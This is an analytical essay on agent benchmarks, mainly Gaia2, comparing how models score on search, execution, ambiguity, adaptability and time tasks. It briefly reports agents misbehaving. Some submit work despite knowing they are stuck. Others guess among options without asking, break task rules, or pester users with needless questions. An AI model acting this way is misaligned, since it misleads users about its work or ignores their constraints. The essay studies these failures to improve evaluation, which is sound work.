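On search, Kimi 2.6 scores between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Gemma 4, a fairly small open model from Google, scores within about a point of Google's proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro. A year earlier, the best open model's search score was less than half of GPT-5's. Open models are probably catching up, since each comparison is between models that one team tested at about the same time. However, Kimi 2.6 ran in a different harness from the others, after scoring near zero in the common one.

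Apart from Claude, the averages don't clearly separate proprietary models from open ones. Kimi 2.6 is two points behind GPT-5.4, and Gemma 4 is a point ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. On adaptability, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 27B both beat GPT-5.4. This comparison may favor the open models, because Caciolai and colleagues turned on thinking mode for them but left the proprietary models at their providers' default effort.

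### Open models succeed less consistently

Pass@3 favors erratic models because one success in three attempts counts as much as three. Caciolai and colleagues also report pass@1 and pass-all-3, and the choice of measure matters far more on the execution split than on the search split.

| Model | Execution pass@1 | Execution pass@3 | Execution pass-all-3 | Search pass@1 | Search pass@3 | Search pass-all-3 |
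|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4 | 88.1 | 69.4 | 84.0 | 95.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.0 | 81.2 | 44.4 | 82.1 | 92.4 | 70.1 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 51.7 | 73.8 | 28.7 | 81.5 | 94.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 54.8 | 77.5 | 26.9 | 58.4 | 79.4 | 31.2 |

Kimi 2.6 is less than four points behind Claude on search by all three measures. On execution it is 14 points behind on pass@3, 28 on pass@1 and 41 on pass-all-3. Either model might suit someone who can check the result and try again. The larger gaps matter for an agent that edits a calendar or sends emails unsupervised, because a failed attempt may already have changed something.

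Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.5 on execution, close to GPT-5.4's 81.2, but it passed all three attempts on only 26.9% of scenarios, compared with 44.4% for GPT-5.4.

### One model stands apart on ambiguity

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.6 on ambiguity, and the other six models scored between 23.1 and 44.4. The gap between first and second place is wider than the gap between second and last. Claude also passed all three attempts on 43.2% of the ambiguity scenarios, about the same share that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi 2.6 and GPT-5.4 passed at least once.

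One developer also stood out on ambiguity in 2025, but that year it was OpenAI. GPT-5 (high) scored 51.9, and the best model from any other developer scored 27.3. The change of leader makes it unlikely that the split reflects only general ability. In 2026, GPT-5.4 ranked second on average but fourth on ambiguity.

### Sparse models do better on search than on execution

The table includes two Qwen 3.6 models. The 27B model is dense, so it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token. The 35B-A3B model is a mixture of experts, which holds 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The 35B-A3B model scored about 7 points higher than the dense model on search and 7 to 13 points lower on the other three splits.

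Caciolai and colleagues found something similar when they tested four sizes of the older Qwen 3.5, averaging pass@1 over eleven languages. On search, a sparse model with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, scored 30.1, almost as high as the dense 27B model's 30.6. On execution, the sparse model scored 9.3 and the dense model 21.4. The dense model even scored slightly higher than a sparse model with 397 billion parameters on execution and ambiguity.

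A model's total size may help it find information, while computation per token may matter more for long sequences of exact actions. This is a guess based on one family of models, whose dense and sparse versions may differ in other ways, such as training. Still, the results suggest that a sparse model's search score is a poor guide to its performance on the rest of the benchmark.

### Why the two years do not join up

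The 2025 and 2026 scores are not directly comparable, because the 2025 table reports pass@1 and the 2026 table reports pass@3. On execution, GPT-5 (high) has 69.2 in the first table and GPT-5.4 has 81.2 in the second, an apparent gain of 12 points. But on pass@1, GPT-5.4 scored 63.0, about six points lower than GPT-5 (high). Caciolai and colleagues say they chose pass@3 for comparability with Gaia2, but the scores in Gaia2's main table and on its leaderboard are pass@1.

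Using pass@1 for both years removes only one of the differences. The harness also changed, from Meta's simple loop to OpenClaw, or to OpenCode for Kimi. Meta ran GPT-5 at high effort, while GPT-5.4 ran at its default. The judge model changed too, but that altered hardly any verdicts in the calibration tests.

The oddest result of the comparison is on ambiguity.

| Model | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Ambiguity |
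|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 pass@1 | 69.2 | 79.6 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.4 (default), 2026 pass@1 | 63.0 | 82.1 | 39.2 | 25.6 |

GPT-5.4 appears to score half as high as its predecessor. Even its pass@3 of 41.4 is below the older model's pass@1, so the choice of measure can't explain the drop.

Lower effort is a plausible cause. GPT-5 scored only 20.6 on ambiguity at minimal effort and 39.6 at low effort, and GPT-5.4's 25.6 lies between the two. But if effort were the only cause, scores on the other splits should have fallen too, since GPT-5 also needed high effort to do well on them. Instead, GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead on search and almost level on adaptability. The new harness may encourage the agent to act instead of reporting a problem, or OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.4 to interrupt its users less. Running GPT-5.4 at high effort in Meta's original harness would help separate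 these explanations. Without that test, the scores are weak evidence that GPT-5.4 handles unclear requests worse than GPT-5 did.

Both teams warn against reading their rankings as final. *ARE* calls its leaderboard a set of "observational comparisons", and Caciolai and colleagues say that a different harness could reorder theirs.

### What the scores cost

Froger and colleagues estimated the cost of each scenario from providers' September 2025 prices. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 (low) had almost the same overall score, but Claude cost roughly three times as much and worked much faster. Relative to cost, Kimi-K2 scored well and Grok-4 scored poorly.

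Claude 4 Sonnet also cost slightly more than GPT-5 (high), which surprised some readers because Claude writes less at each step. The *Gaia2 Leaderboard Update* post explains that Claude takes more steps, and that most of the cost comes from text the model reads rather than writes. The model rereads its whole context before every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the context holds 100,000 tokens after 50 steps, but the model has read about 2.5 million in total. After 25 steps it has read 650,000, so halving the steps cuts the reading by about three quarters.

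The thinking versions of Claude and Qwen3 wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps, which kept Claude's cost about the same and lowered Qwen3's. Claude also scored higher with thinking. Meta's harness deleted the model's reasoning after each step, so long reasoning did not add to what the model had to reread later.

Froger and colleagues also plotted how many scenarios each model solves within a given budget. For a budget *B*, the curve counts

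$$S(B)=\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{\text{scenario } i \text{ passed and cost less than } B\}.$$

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored highest with very small budgets. Every curve levelled off as the budget grew, which Froger and colleagues took as a sign that current models or harnesses lack something needed for further progress.

The levelling off is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. The curve sorts finished runs by price, so it must go flat after the most expensive success, even if the model could have solved more tasks with a larger budget. GPT-5's three effort settings are a better test of extra spending, because the model did more work at the higher settings. Its overall score rose by 16.4 points from minimal to low effort and by 7.5 from low to high, which looks like diminishing returns but not yet a ceiling.

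### Do better agents make more tool calls?

The 2025 models that made more calls per scenario tended to score higher. Froger and colleagues describe the correlation as high and conclude that exploration is important. They found that scores also rose with the amount of text a model wrote, although Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi-K2 did well with relatively little. All the models used the phone's apps in nearly the same proportions, so a preference for particular apps can't explain the differences in score.

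More tool calls do not necessarily improve an agent's score. The thinking versions of Claude and Qwen3 took fewer steps than the ordinary versions and scored higher. When Caciolai and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in other languages, it made 21.6% more tool calls than in English and scored lower. The increase in calls was no larger in the scenarios where it lost accuracy than in the others.

Some of the correlation may arise because failing lowers an agent's call count. In a scenario with several turns, the verifier ends the run as soon as the agent fails one, so an agent that fails the first turn never makes the calls that later turns require.

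### How people compare

*ARE* reports that non-expert annotators were able to complete the tasks but were slower than every model, partly because the test interface was clumsier than a real phone. Neither the paper's results table nor the leaderboard includes a human score to compare with GPT-5's 69.2% on execution or 51.9% on ambiguity.

The missing figures matter most for the strict splits. A person or a model that accidentally saves an apartment twice would fail under the verifier's rules, and people do make such slips in long repetitive tasks. On the time split, GPT-5 (high) failed every task in the standard mode, largely because it was too slow, and people were slower still. "Can solve every task" probably means that a person can work out what to do, not that people would score 100% with the same timing and verifier.

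## What do the ambiguity and adaptability splits ask of an agent?

Both splits test whether an agent can give up its first plan when something goes wrong. In ambiguity scenarios, the user's request has a problem from the start, while in adaptability scenarios the problem comes later and is caused by something the agent did. The prompt warns the agent in both cases, so a high score shows that the agent copes with problems the user told it to expect, not how it behaves without a warning.

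### Six yoga sessions and a dinner

Gaia2 has two types of ambiguity scenario. Some requests are impossible or contradictory, as when the user orders a cab without giving a pickup location or wants to buy something that is out of stock. Others have several valid answers, and either the ambiguity is obvious or guessing would be risky.

In one example from Froger and colleagues, the user asks the agent to add an hour of yoga to the calendar at 6 p.m. every day from 16 to 21 October 2024 and says, "Ask me in case there are conflicts." If the calendar already has a dinner at 6:30 on the 18th, then under the annotation guidelines the agent should complete the unambiguous steps and then tell the user about the problem. The oracle actions would therefore be five calendar events and one message about the 18th.

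An agent that never checks the calendar books all six sessions and fails the verifier's count check. Froger and colleagues describe this as the usual mistake, since models tend to carry out the first approach that looks valid. If an agent books the right five sessions but reports that everything went smoothly, it passes the count check, but the judge rejects its message.

An agent that finds the dinner and asks what to do before booking anything would also fail, because five of the expected actions are missing. Some users would prefer this behaviour, since they might decide to move the whole series to 8 p.m. after learning about the dinner, and would then have to change five events if the agent had already booked them.

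### What the prompt gives away

The guidelines require the prompt to tell the agent clearly to detect and report ambiguities. This is easy to miss because the main table of examples in the Gaia2 paper omits the last sentence of the yoga request, which gives that instruction. Without it, the request looks like a test of whether an agent will ask unprompted.

Ambiguity scenarios also have only one turn, so the run ends when the agent sends its message, and the user never replies. The split therefore tests whether the agent notices the problem, does the clear part of the task and stops. It doesn't test whether the agent can decide for itself when a question is worth asking, or whether it can use the answer. It barely tests how the question is worded, since the judge would probably accept "You have a dinner on the 18th" as readily as a message that proposed two free slots.

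The designers included the explicit instruction because users differ in how often, and when, they want an agent to raise such problems. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how much an agent's questioning can vary with what it is told about the user. They removed details from tasks in three existing benchmarks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. In one test, they also added a note about the user to the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the note described a user waiting in a live session to answer questions, the model asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When it described a busy executive who should not be disturbed, the model asked 124. The extra questions helped, but neither number is right for every user.

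The verifier accepts only one solution, so without the instruction to look for conflicts, an annotator would have to decide how much interruption everybody wants. Requiring the instruction is sensible, but it makes low scores more informative than high ones. An agent that misses the dinner after being told to look for conflicts clearly has a problem, but one that finds it may still book over a dinner when another user just says "yoga at six all week".

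Every scenario in the ambiguity split contains a problem, so the score also can't show whether an agent reports problems out of habit. Such an agent would lose points on execution tasks, where a needless question ends the turn before the work is complete. Counting those questions on the execution split would show whether a high ambiguity score comes from detecting problems well or from a general tendency to object.

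The exact wording of a request matters more on the ambiguity split than on the adaptability split. When Caciolai and colleagues translated Gaia2 into ten languages, Claude Opus 4.7's pass@3 on ambiguity fell from 71.6 in English to an average of 59.7, while on adaptability it fell only from 75.6 to 73.0. Their linguists found that translation amplified ambiguities latent in the English. They also traced the most serious cases of agents doing too much in Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian to the loss of cues such as articles and plural endings, without which a request to save one apartment can look like a request to save them all.

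### Benchmarks in which the user answers

In several newer benchmarks, a simulated user replies to the agent, which must then use the reply. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) altered tasks in a simulation of nine everyday apps to create 516 tasks that require a conversation. In one, the user wants to email a friend a note about workouts, but there are two, "workout plan" and "workout motivation". In another, the user gives an email address that doesn't exist. Other tasks require the agent to get approval before it goes ahead, for example when the money the user's brother sent for some shopping doesn't match the total price.

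A language model plays the user and has a list of questions it can answer. For example, if the agent asks which workout note to attach, the simulated user chooses the one about motivation. If the agent asks something that isn't on the list, the user declines to answer, with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself". To pass, the agent must ask every listed question and leave the apps in the correct final state. Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 of the simulated user's replies and found four errors.

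Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest overall, at 48.6%. It passed 61.8% of the infeasible tasks and 50.0% of the underspecified ones, but only 35.7% of tasks that combined two or three kinds of problem. The agents' instructions and worked examples included conversations with the user, so even here they had a strong hint that they might need to ask.

Chen and colleagues ran two controls with GPT-5.5, which passed 41.8% of the tasks in the normal setting. The model completed 78.1% when the prompt included all the user's answers, and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to answer. Since it could usually do the work once it had the answers, most of its failures in the normal setting came from not getting or not using the information. Passing in the normal setting also requires asking the right questions, but this slightly stricter standard is unlikely to explain the 36-point gap between that setting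 and the first control.

A similar control would help on Gaia2. If the agent passed when the yoga prompt mentioned the dinner on the 18th, it probably failed earlier because it didn't notice the dinner. If it still failed, the cause would lie in the bookings or the message.

### Counting the needless questions

Chen and colleagues don't deduct points for extra questions, because an unlisted question can still be reasonable. Their scoring therefore doesn't show whether an agent asks good questions or just many of them. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) penalizes needless questions. Its 300 tasks come from software engineering and database querying, and each contains three to five "blockers", gaps the agent can't fill by itself. For example, the agent may have to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database that doesn't define "quick".

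The agent has a tool for asking a human, played by a language model. It returns the missing information if the question targets a blocker, and otherwise returns the words "irrelevant question". Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. The benchmark combines them as

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

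Ask-F1 penalizes agents that ask too many questions. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 0.80 but a precision of 0.08, so its Ask-F1 is about 0.15.

The four models that Trinh and colleagues tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information. When the models had to ask for missing information, the best one solved 39.3% of the database tasks and 9.4% of the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models lack judgement, not skill. However, part of the drop occurs because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently, would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts.

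An agent often can't see gaps like these at the start. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's tools for exploring the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. In the yoga scenario, too, the request looks fine until the agent opens the calendar.

They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding useful questions and penalising irrelevant ones. Training on database tasks improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The evidence is modest, with only 30 held-out tasks in each field, but it suggests that knowing when to ask is partly a general skill, which is the assumption behind a split named after ambiguity.

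Some questions to the user are needless because the agent could have found the answer itself. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, sorts details into those the agent can infer from the user's history and those only the user knows. The same distinction could matter in Gaia2, where the phone holds a history of cab rides. An agent could easily infer a missing pickup location for a user who always leaves from home, but might have to ask a user who leaves from different places.

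Agents that ask questions more often do not always benefit more from asking. On one of the three benchmarks that Pu and colleagues adapted, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73%, but access to the simulated user raised each model's pass@3 by 32 points.

### Right answers from lucky guesses

A benchmark that checks only the final state can reward an agent for guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that use a web browser while receiving first-person images, includes 28 tasks with an ambiguous request. Four agents reached the correct final state in 78 of 112 runs. A review of those successes found that in 69 of them the agent had chosen an item while at least two were still plausible. It had received a clarifying reply first in only three.

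This problem affects Gaia2 much less. The agent in the yoga task can't pass by guessing what the user would want on the 18th, because the oracle actions include a message about the clash but no booking for that day.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives the agent no reply, but it handles the agent's questions differently. It makes some part of each of 48 tasks vague or missing, and runs five models in four harnesses. A run that stops to ask counts as incomplete. To estimate how much asking might have helped, the paper replaces each such run's result with the same model and harness's average on the complete version of the task. When the goal was missing, this raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%.

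That estimate assumes the user's answer would restore everything the agent needed. AM-Bench also includes a harsher condition in which the request leaves out a rule the agent must obey. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks and broke the rule in every one they finished. This result is weak evidence of whether they can notice ambiguity, because a request with a missing rule can look complete.

### Do these benchmarks rank models as Gaia2 does?

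Two models appear under the same name in both HiL-Bench and the 2026 Gaia2 results, and a third appears in both but in neighbouring versions. The table gives percentages, with pass rates over three attempts.

| Model | Gaia2 ambiguity | HiL-Bench database, passed | HiL-Bench software, passed | Database Ask-F1 | Software Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (4.7 on Gaia2, 4.6 on HiL-Bench) | 71.6 | 39.3 | 9.4 | 57.5 | 29.9 |
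| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 35.3 | 5.3 | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.4 | 17.3 | 1.3 | 32.1 | 35.6 |

Claude has the highest pass rate in all three columns, followed by Gemini and then GPT-5.4. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only three models, and Gemini leads GPT-5.4 on Gaia2 by only about five scenarios out of 160. The models also ranked in the same order on the database tasks when they had all the information, so general skill may account for part of the agreement.

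The models rank differently on the quality of their questions. Claude had the best Ask-F1 on database tasks but the worst on software tasks, a difference that a single ambiguity score can't show. Only 26% of its questions on software tasks targeted a blocker.

Trinh and colleagues also found that Claude often recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, which accounted for 45% of one category of its failures. An instruction to report problems targets this habit and may be one reason Claude does so well on Gaia2's ambiguity split. If so, its lead would shrink with users who don't give the instruction. Running the scenarios with and without the instruction would test this.

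AppWorld-UL and the 2026 Gaia2 results both cover Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.6. When the agents wrote code to operate the apps, Claude led by 50.0% to 28.4% on underspecified tasks and by 61.8% to 41.2% on infeasible ones, which agrees with the Gaia2 results. When they made ordinary tool calls instead, Claude still led on underspecified tasks, by 33.3% to 26.5%, but Kimi led on infeasible ones, by 32.4% to 25.5%. The harness also affects how often agents ask for clarification. Agents in one of AM-Bench's four harnesses asked in 26.6% of runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

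The newer benchmarks also offer some evidence on why GPT-5.4 scored lower on Gaia2's ambiguity split than GPT-5 had at high effort. In *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% to 97% of runs, more than any other model. In HiL-Bench, the later GPT-5.4 resolved only 23% to 27% of the blockers by asking. This fits the idea that OpenAI trained its newer models to interrupt less, but the evidence is weak because the rate of asking varies so much with the set-up. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions on underspecified tasks from a simulated software company, while Pu and colleagues had found 87% on tasks from the same company.

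### Adapting to a friend's reply

Adaptability scenarios all have the same four steps. In the example about viewing a property with a friend, they might go like this:

1. The user asks the agent to arrange the viewing with Kaida. The request also covers what to do if she suggests another property or time.
2. The agent saves the property, puts the viewing in the calendar, writes to Kaida and tells the user that it has done so.
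3. Kaida replies that she would rather see a different property, an hour later.
4. The agent replaces the saved property and moves the calendar event.

The event in step 3 always follows from something the agent did, such as sending an email or booking a ride. Annotators also add distractors, which resemble the relevant event and are meant to mislead the agent. Another friend might write to suggest a new time for lunch, and an agent that moved the viewing in response would fail. The noise split's random events are easier to dismiss because they have nothing to do with the task.

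As on the ambiguity split, the user warns the agent. The prompt must tell the agent to send a message after the initial work and explain what it may do if the event occurs, without spelling out the steps. The agent doesn't have to watch for the event, because by default it is notified of new messages and cancelled rides.

The agent still has to recognise which event matters and revise the plan without mistakes. But it doesn't have to discover a change nobody mentioned, or judge whether the user would accept a new plan. A user who hadn't foreseen Kaida's reply might want the agent to check before it moved anything.

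The user's goal also stays the same throughout. In *AgentChangeBench* (2025), the simulated customer changes goals during the conversation, across 315 tasks in banking, retail and air travel. It reports recovery after the change separately from overall success, efficiency and redundancy, whereas Gaia2's adaptability split has no separate recovery score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered fastest and GPT-4o performed most evenly across the three businesses, though both models are now old.

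### A failed first turn ends the scenario

The message to the user in step 2 ends the first turn, and Kaida's reply arrives only if the agent's work so far passes the verifier. Froger and colleagues designed it this way because annotators write the later events assuming that the earlier work went to plan. Kaida's reply, for example, would make no sense if the agent had never written to her.

On scenarios whose solutions are hidden, the verifier can't run between turns, so the simulation moves on after every message to the user. The pass rule is the same, since the agent must get every turn right. For a scenario with two turns, the chance of passing is

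$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{turn 1}) \times P(\text{turn 2} \mid \text{turn 1}).$$

The last term is the chance of passing the second turn given a pass on the first. It is the part that measures adapting, and the published score doesn't show it separately. Two agents can have the same score for different reasons:

| | Passes turn one | Adapts, given that pass | Adaptability score |
|---|---|---|---|
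| Agent A | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Agent B | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

In 100 scenarios, A would reach Kaida's reply 60 times and B would reach it 78 times, but each would handle it correctly 39 times. A adapts better, and B is better at arranging the original viewing. If B improved its first-turn rate to 0.82, it would overtake A on the adaptability split without adapting any better.

The 2025 results suggest that this could matter in practice. Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking scored 42.1% on adaptability and 62.1% on execution, while Kimi-K2 scored 24.0% and 34.2%. If each model passed the first turn as often as it passed execution scenarios, Claude would have adapted in 68% of the scenarios where it passed the first turn, and Kimi-K2 in 70%. The whole 18-point gap in adaptability would then come from the first turn. This is a rough guess, because a first turn may well be easier than a full execution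 scenario, but the published scores can't rule it out.

### What a conditional score would add

Gaia2 could report the first-turn pass rate and the conditional rate alongside its current score. This would need no new runs on scenarios with known solutions, because the verifier already judges each turn. Developers would then know whether an agent needs to execute more carefully or respond better to new information.

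The conditional rate is also biased. A weak agent passes the first turn mainly in easy scenarios, where the second turn is probably easier too, so its conditional rate would overstate its ability. Comparing two agents only on the scenarios where both passed the first turn would remove some of this bias, but it would also shrink the sample. Even A's 65% would rest on only 96 of the 160 scenarios, which gives a standard error of about five points if each scenario counts once.

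A cleaner comparison would start every agent from the same point in a scenario. ARE's interface already lets developers go back to an earlier point in a run, edit a step and replay the scenario from there. Researchers could carry out the annotator's actions for the first turn, deliver Kaida's reply and let each agent take over. Every agent would then face all 160 replies, however well it arranges viewings. But each agent would be revising a plan that someone else had carried out, which may be harder than revising its own.

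## Does the time split measure a sense of time or the speed of the model?

The standard time score depends on both a model's sense of time and its speed, and speed mattered a lot for the slowest models of 2025. GPT-5 (high) failed every attempt when the simulated clock ran during its reasoning, but passed about a third of the scenarios when the clock paused while it reasoned. A low score on this split is therefore weak evidence that a model can't plan around time.

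### Four kinds of deadline

Froger and colleagues sort time tasks by whether the clock or an event triggers them, and by whether the agent must act once or repeatedly.

| | Act once | Act repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Set off by the clock | Send Jo a follow-up message in two minutes if she hasn't replied. | Every minute for the next four minutes, delete any new emails. |
| Set off by an event | Buy red running shoes as soon as the shop has them in size 6 for under $100. | For the next two minutes, delete any email containing "Black Friday" as soon as it arrives. |

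Annotators could combine these kinds in one scenario. They had to state the timing precisely in the request, add distracting events and keep the scenario solvable within five minutes. The five-minute limit makes scenarios easier to write and run, but the split therefore tests punctuality over minutes, not whether an agent remembers a task for next week.

The verifier accepts an action from 5 seconds before it is due to 25 seconds after. It measures the delay from the event the action depends on. If the user wants a cab three minutes after a message, the three minutes start when the agent sends the message, so a slow search for the right contact doesn't make the cab late. Annotators write "immediately" as a delay of two seconds, which gives the agent until 27 seconds after the event.

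The agent can use tools instead of a sense of time. *ARE* describes three: one returns the current time, one pauses for a set period, and one pauses until the next notification. An agent waiting for shoes to appear in the shop needs more initiative. It has to keep checking, because the default notification setting doesn't announce new items.

### The same decisions at two speeds

Suppose the user asks the agent to message a colleague about who is ordering the cab, and to order one if the colleague hasn't replied after three minutes. Two models make identical decisions. Each sends the message, waits three minutes, checks Chats and orders the cab. One takes 4 seconds to generate each step and the other takes 40.

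| Event | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Message goes out | 0:00 | 0:00 |
| Agent calls the wait tool | 0:04 | 0:40 |
| Wait ends | 3:04 | 3:40 |
| Agent checks Chats and finds no reply | 3:08 | 4:20 |
| Agent orders the cab | 3:12 | 5:00 |

The verifier accepts the cab between 2:55 and 3:25, so the fast model passes and the slow one fails. A model that takes three steps after the message and waits the full three minutes passes only if each step takes about 8 seconds or less.

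The slow model could still pass by allowing for its own speed. If it waited only one minute, it would check Chats at 2:20 and order the cab at 3:00. But it would miss a reply that arrived at 2:50, because the standard harness shows notifications to the model only before each step.

Planning ahead doesn't help the slow model on the "Black Friday" task, because it can't delete an email before the email arrives, and a single step takes it 40 seconds when only 27 are allowed. Good planning can therefore make up for slow generation on tasks triggered by the clock, but often not on tasks triggered by an event, so it would be useful to score the two groups separately.

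### What happens when thinking takes no time

In instant mode, the time a model spends generating text doesn't advance the simulated clock, so both models in the example would order the cab at exactly 3:00.

| Model | Default mode | Instant mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.0 | 34.4 |

Froger and colleagues report that every model improved in instant mode, with the largest gains for reasoning models and modest ones for weaker models. The order of these two models also reversed.

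GPT-5's score on the time split rose by 34.4 points in instant mode, which doesn't give the model a better internal clock. Its 0.0% in default mode therefore can't be a measure of how well it understands instructions such as "after three minutes". This undercuts a common reading of the split, including that of El Filali and Bedar, who say that Gaia2 stresses a known weakness of frontier models and attribute that weakness to the lack of a "coherent clock" inside the model.

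Instant mode also makes planning easier, since the model no longer has to allow for its own delays. The 34.4 points therefore include both deadlines that GPT-5 was too slow to meet under any plan and deadlines that it could have met by starting earlier, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Instant mode doesn't isolate a sense of time either, because a time scenario also requires the agent to find the right people, ignore distractors and make the right number of write actions. GPT-5 (high) scored 34.4% in instant mode and 40.4% on adaptability, which has similar demands without the tight deadlines. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is rough, but many of the instant-mode failures probably have little to do with time.

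### Does better reasoning mean worse timing?

Froger and colleagues describe "inverse scaling" on the time split, in which models score higher on execution but lower on time as they think longer. GPT-5 is the clearest case, getting both its best execution score and its worst time score at high effort.

The pattern doesn't hold for models in general. Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better on both splits with extended thinking, and the correlation between execution and time scores is about +0.4 across all 14 entries in the paper's main results. Weak models often fail time scenarios because they make the wrong calls, even if they make them quickly. A model has to be both competent and fast, so longer reasoning can help or hurt depending on which it lacks.

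GPT-4o is a good example of how much speed can help a model. It scored 8.3 on execution, less than a quarter of Kimi-K2's 34.2, but it scored higher on time, 5.8 to 0.8.

### Three reasons for a missed deadline

An agent can plan its time badly. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* describes a scenario in which the user wants a cab booked and a group message sent if a guest, Deniz, confirms a booking by email within three minutes. Other people also write, including one who says she will be there on Sunday. One multi-agent system requested a 180-second wait, concluded that no confirmation had come and stopped, although the verifier required a cab booking. Faster generation probably wouldn't have fixed this, because the system waited the full three minutes and then misjudged whether Deniz had replied.

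The other two reasons are slow generation and slow servers. The time a response takes is roughly

$$L = N \times t + d,$$

where *N* is the number of tokens the model generates, *t* is the time per token and *d* is the delay from the network and from queues at the provider. The model and its effort setting largely determine *N*. The time per token depends on the size of the model but also on the chips that run it, and *d* depends on the provider. Two companies serving the same open-weight model could therefore get different time scores.

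Outages and rate limits don't count against a model on Gaia2, but slow responses from a busy server do. In *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek v4.1 Flash had a median response time of 5.4 seconds on one game, but one response in 20 took about 50 seconds or more. Its thinking mode was off, so long reasoning is an unlikely cause. A delay that long would exceed Gaia2's 25-second allowance, even if the agent had planned everything correctly.

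### What parallel tool calls can rule out

The standard harness might also make agents late because it allows only one tool call per step. To message four colleagues, an agent has to generate four steps. Froger and colleagues tested this by letting models make several calls at once.

| Model | Time score, one call per step | Time score, parallel calls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.2 | 2.0 |
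| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The changes are small enough to be noise. GPT-5 (low) finished time scenarios 207 seconds sooner on average but didn't score higher. Some of that difference may come from runs that failed earlier, since the verifier can end a run at the first failed turn.

Froger and colleagues conclude that the main limit is the models' capabilities, "such as sequential reasoning and temporal planning", and not the harness. Their evidence is that scores with parallel calls remain far below those in instant mode. But instant mode removes only the delay from generation and doesn't change the model's reasoning ability. Claude scores 9.5 with parallel calls and 26.7 in instant mode, and this gap is evidence that generation time lowers its score.

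Parallel calls were unlikely to close that gap. They help when calls are independent, like the four messages, but many deadlines depend on a chain of steps. In the cab example, the agent can't check for replies until the wait ends, and it can't decide whether to order until it has checked. The experiment rules out the one-call limit as the main problem for these four models, but not slow generation. It also didn't include GPT-5 (high), which had the most to gain from speed.

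The conclusion about capabilities fits the failures that remain in instant mode much better. Claude still fails 73.3% of attempts there, and neither slow servers nor slow generation can explain those failures. To learn how many are failures of timing, the researchers could count how many runs the verifier rejected because an action came too early or too late, and how many it rejected for other reasons.

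### Agents in games that don't pause

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. They built three video games, where a late decision has obvious consequences. Each game advances after the agent has generated a fixed number of tokens. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction. Counting tokens removes the effect of differences between servers, so the results reflect how much the model writes and what it decides.

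An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per game step, but only 0.05 when it had 4,000. Its plans often suited a situation that had already changed. An agent that always answered quickly kept a steady score under time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. Wen and colleagues combined the two approaches in AgileThinker, where one model plans continuously while a second reads its unfinished reasoning and chooses an action in time. Under the same increase in time pressure, AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

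A year later, Pan and colleagues compared a slow reasoning model with a fast one on the same tasks at several clock speeds. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, a "decision model" that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing out its reasoning, took about half a second. The table shows their average scores, out of 100, across six games.

| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
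| Paused while the model decides | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times live speed | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice live speed | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol won five of the six games when they paused, but was far behind when they kept running. GPT-5 and Claude showed a smaller reversal on Gaia2. The games require much faster responses than Gaia2's simulated phone. A 19-second response is too slow when Mario is about to hit an enemy, but it could still meet an "immediately" deadline on Gaia2 if the task needed only one step.

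Speed alone wasn't enough either. Open-Jev-2B responded even faster than Jev and averaged only 1.65. No model in the live comparison scored above 16.62.

### Can a model learn to manage its time?

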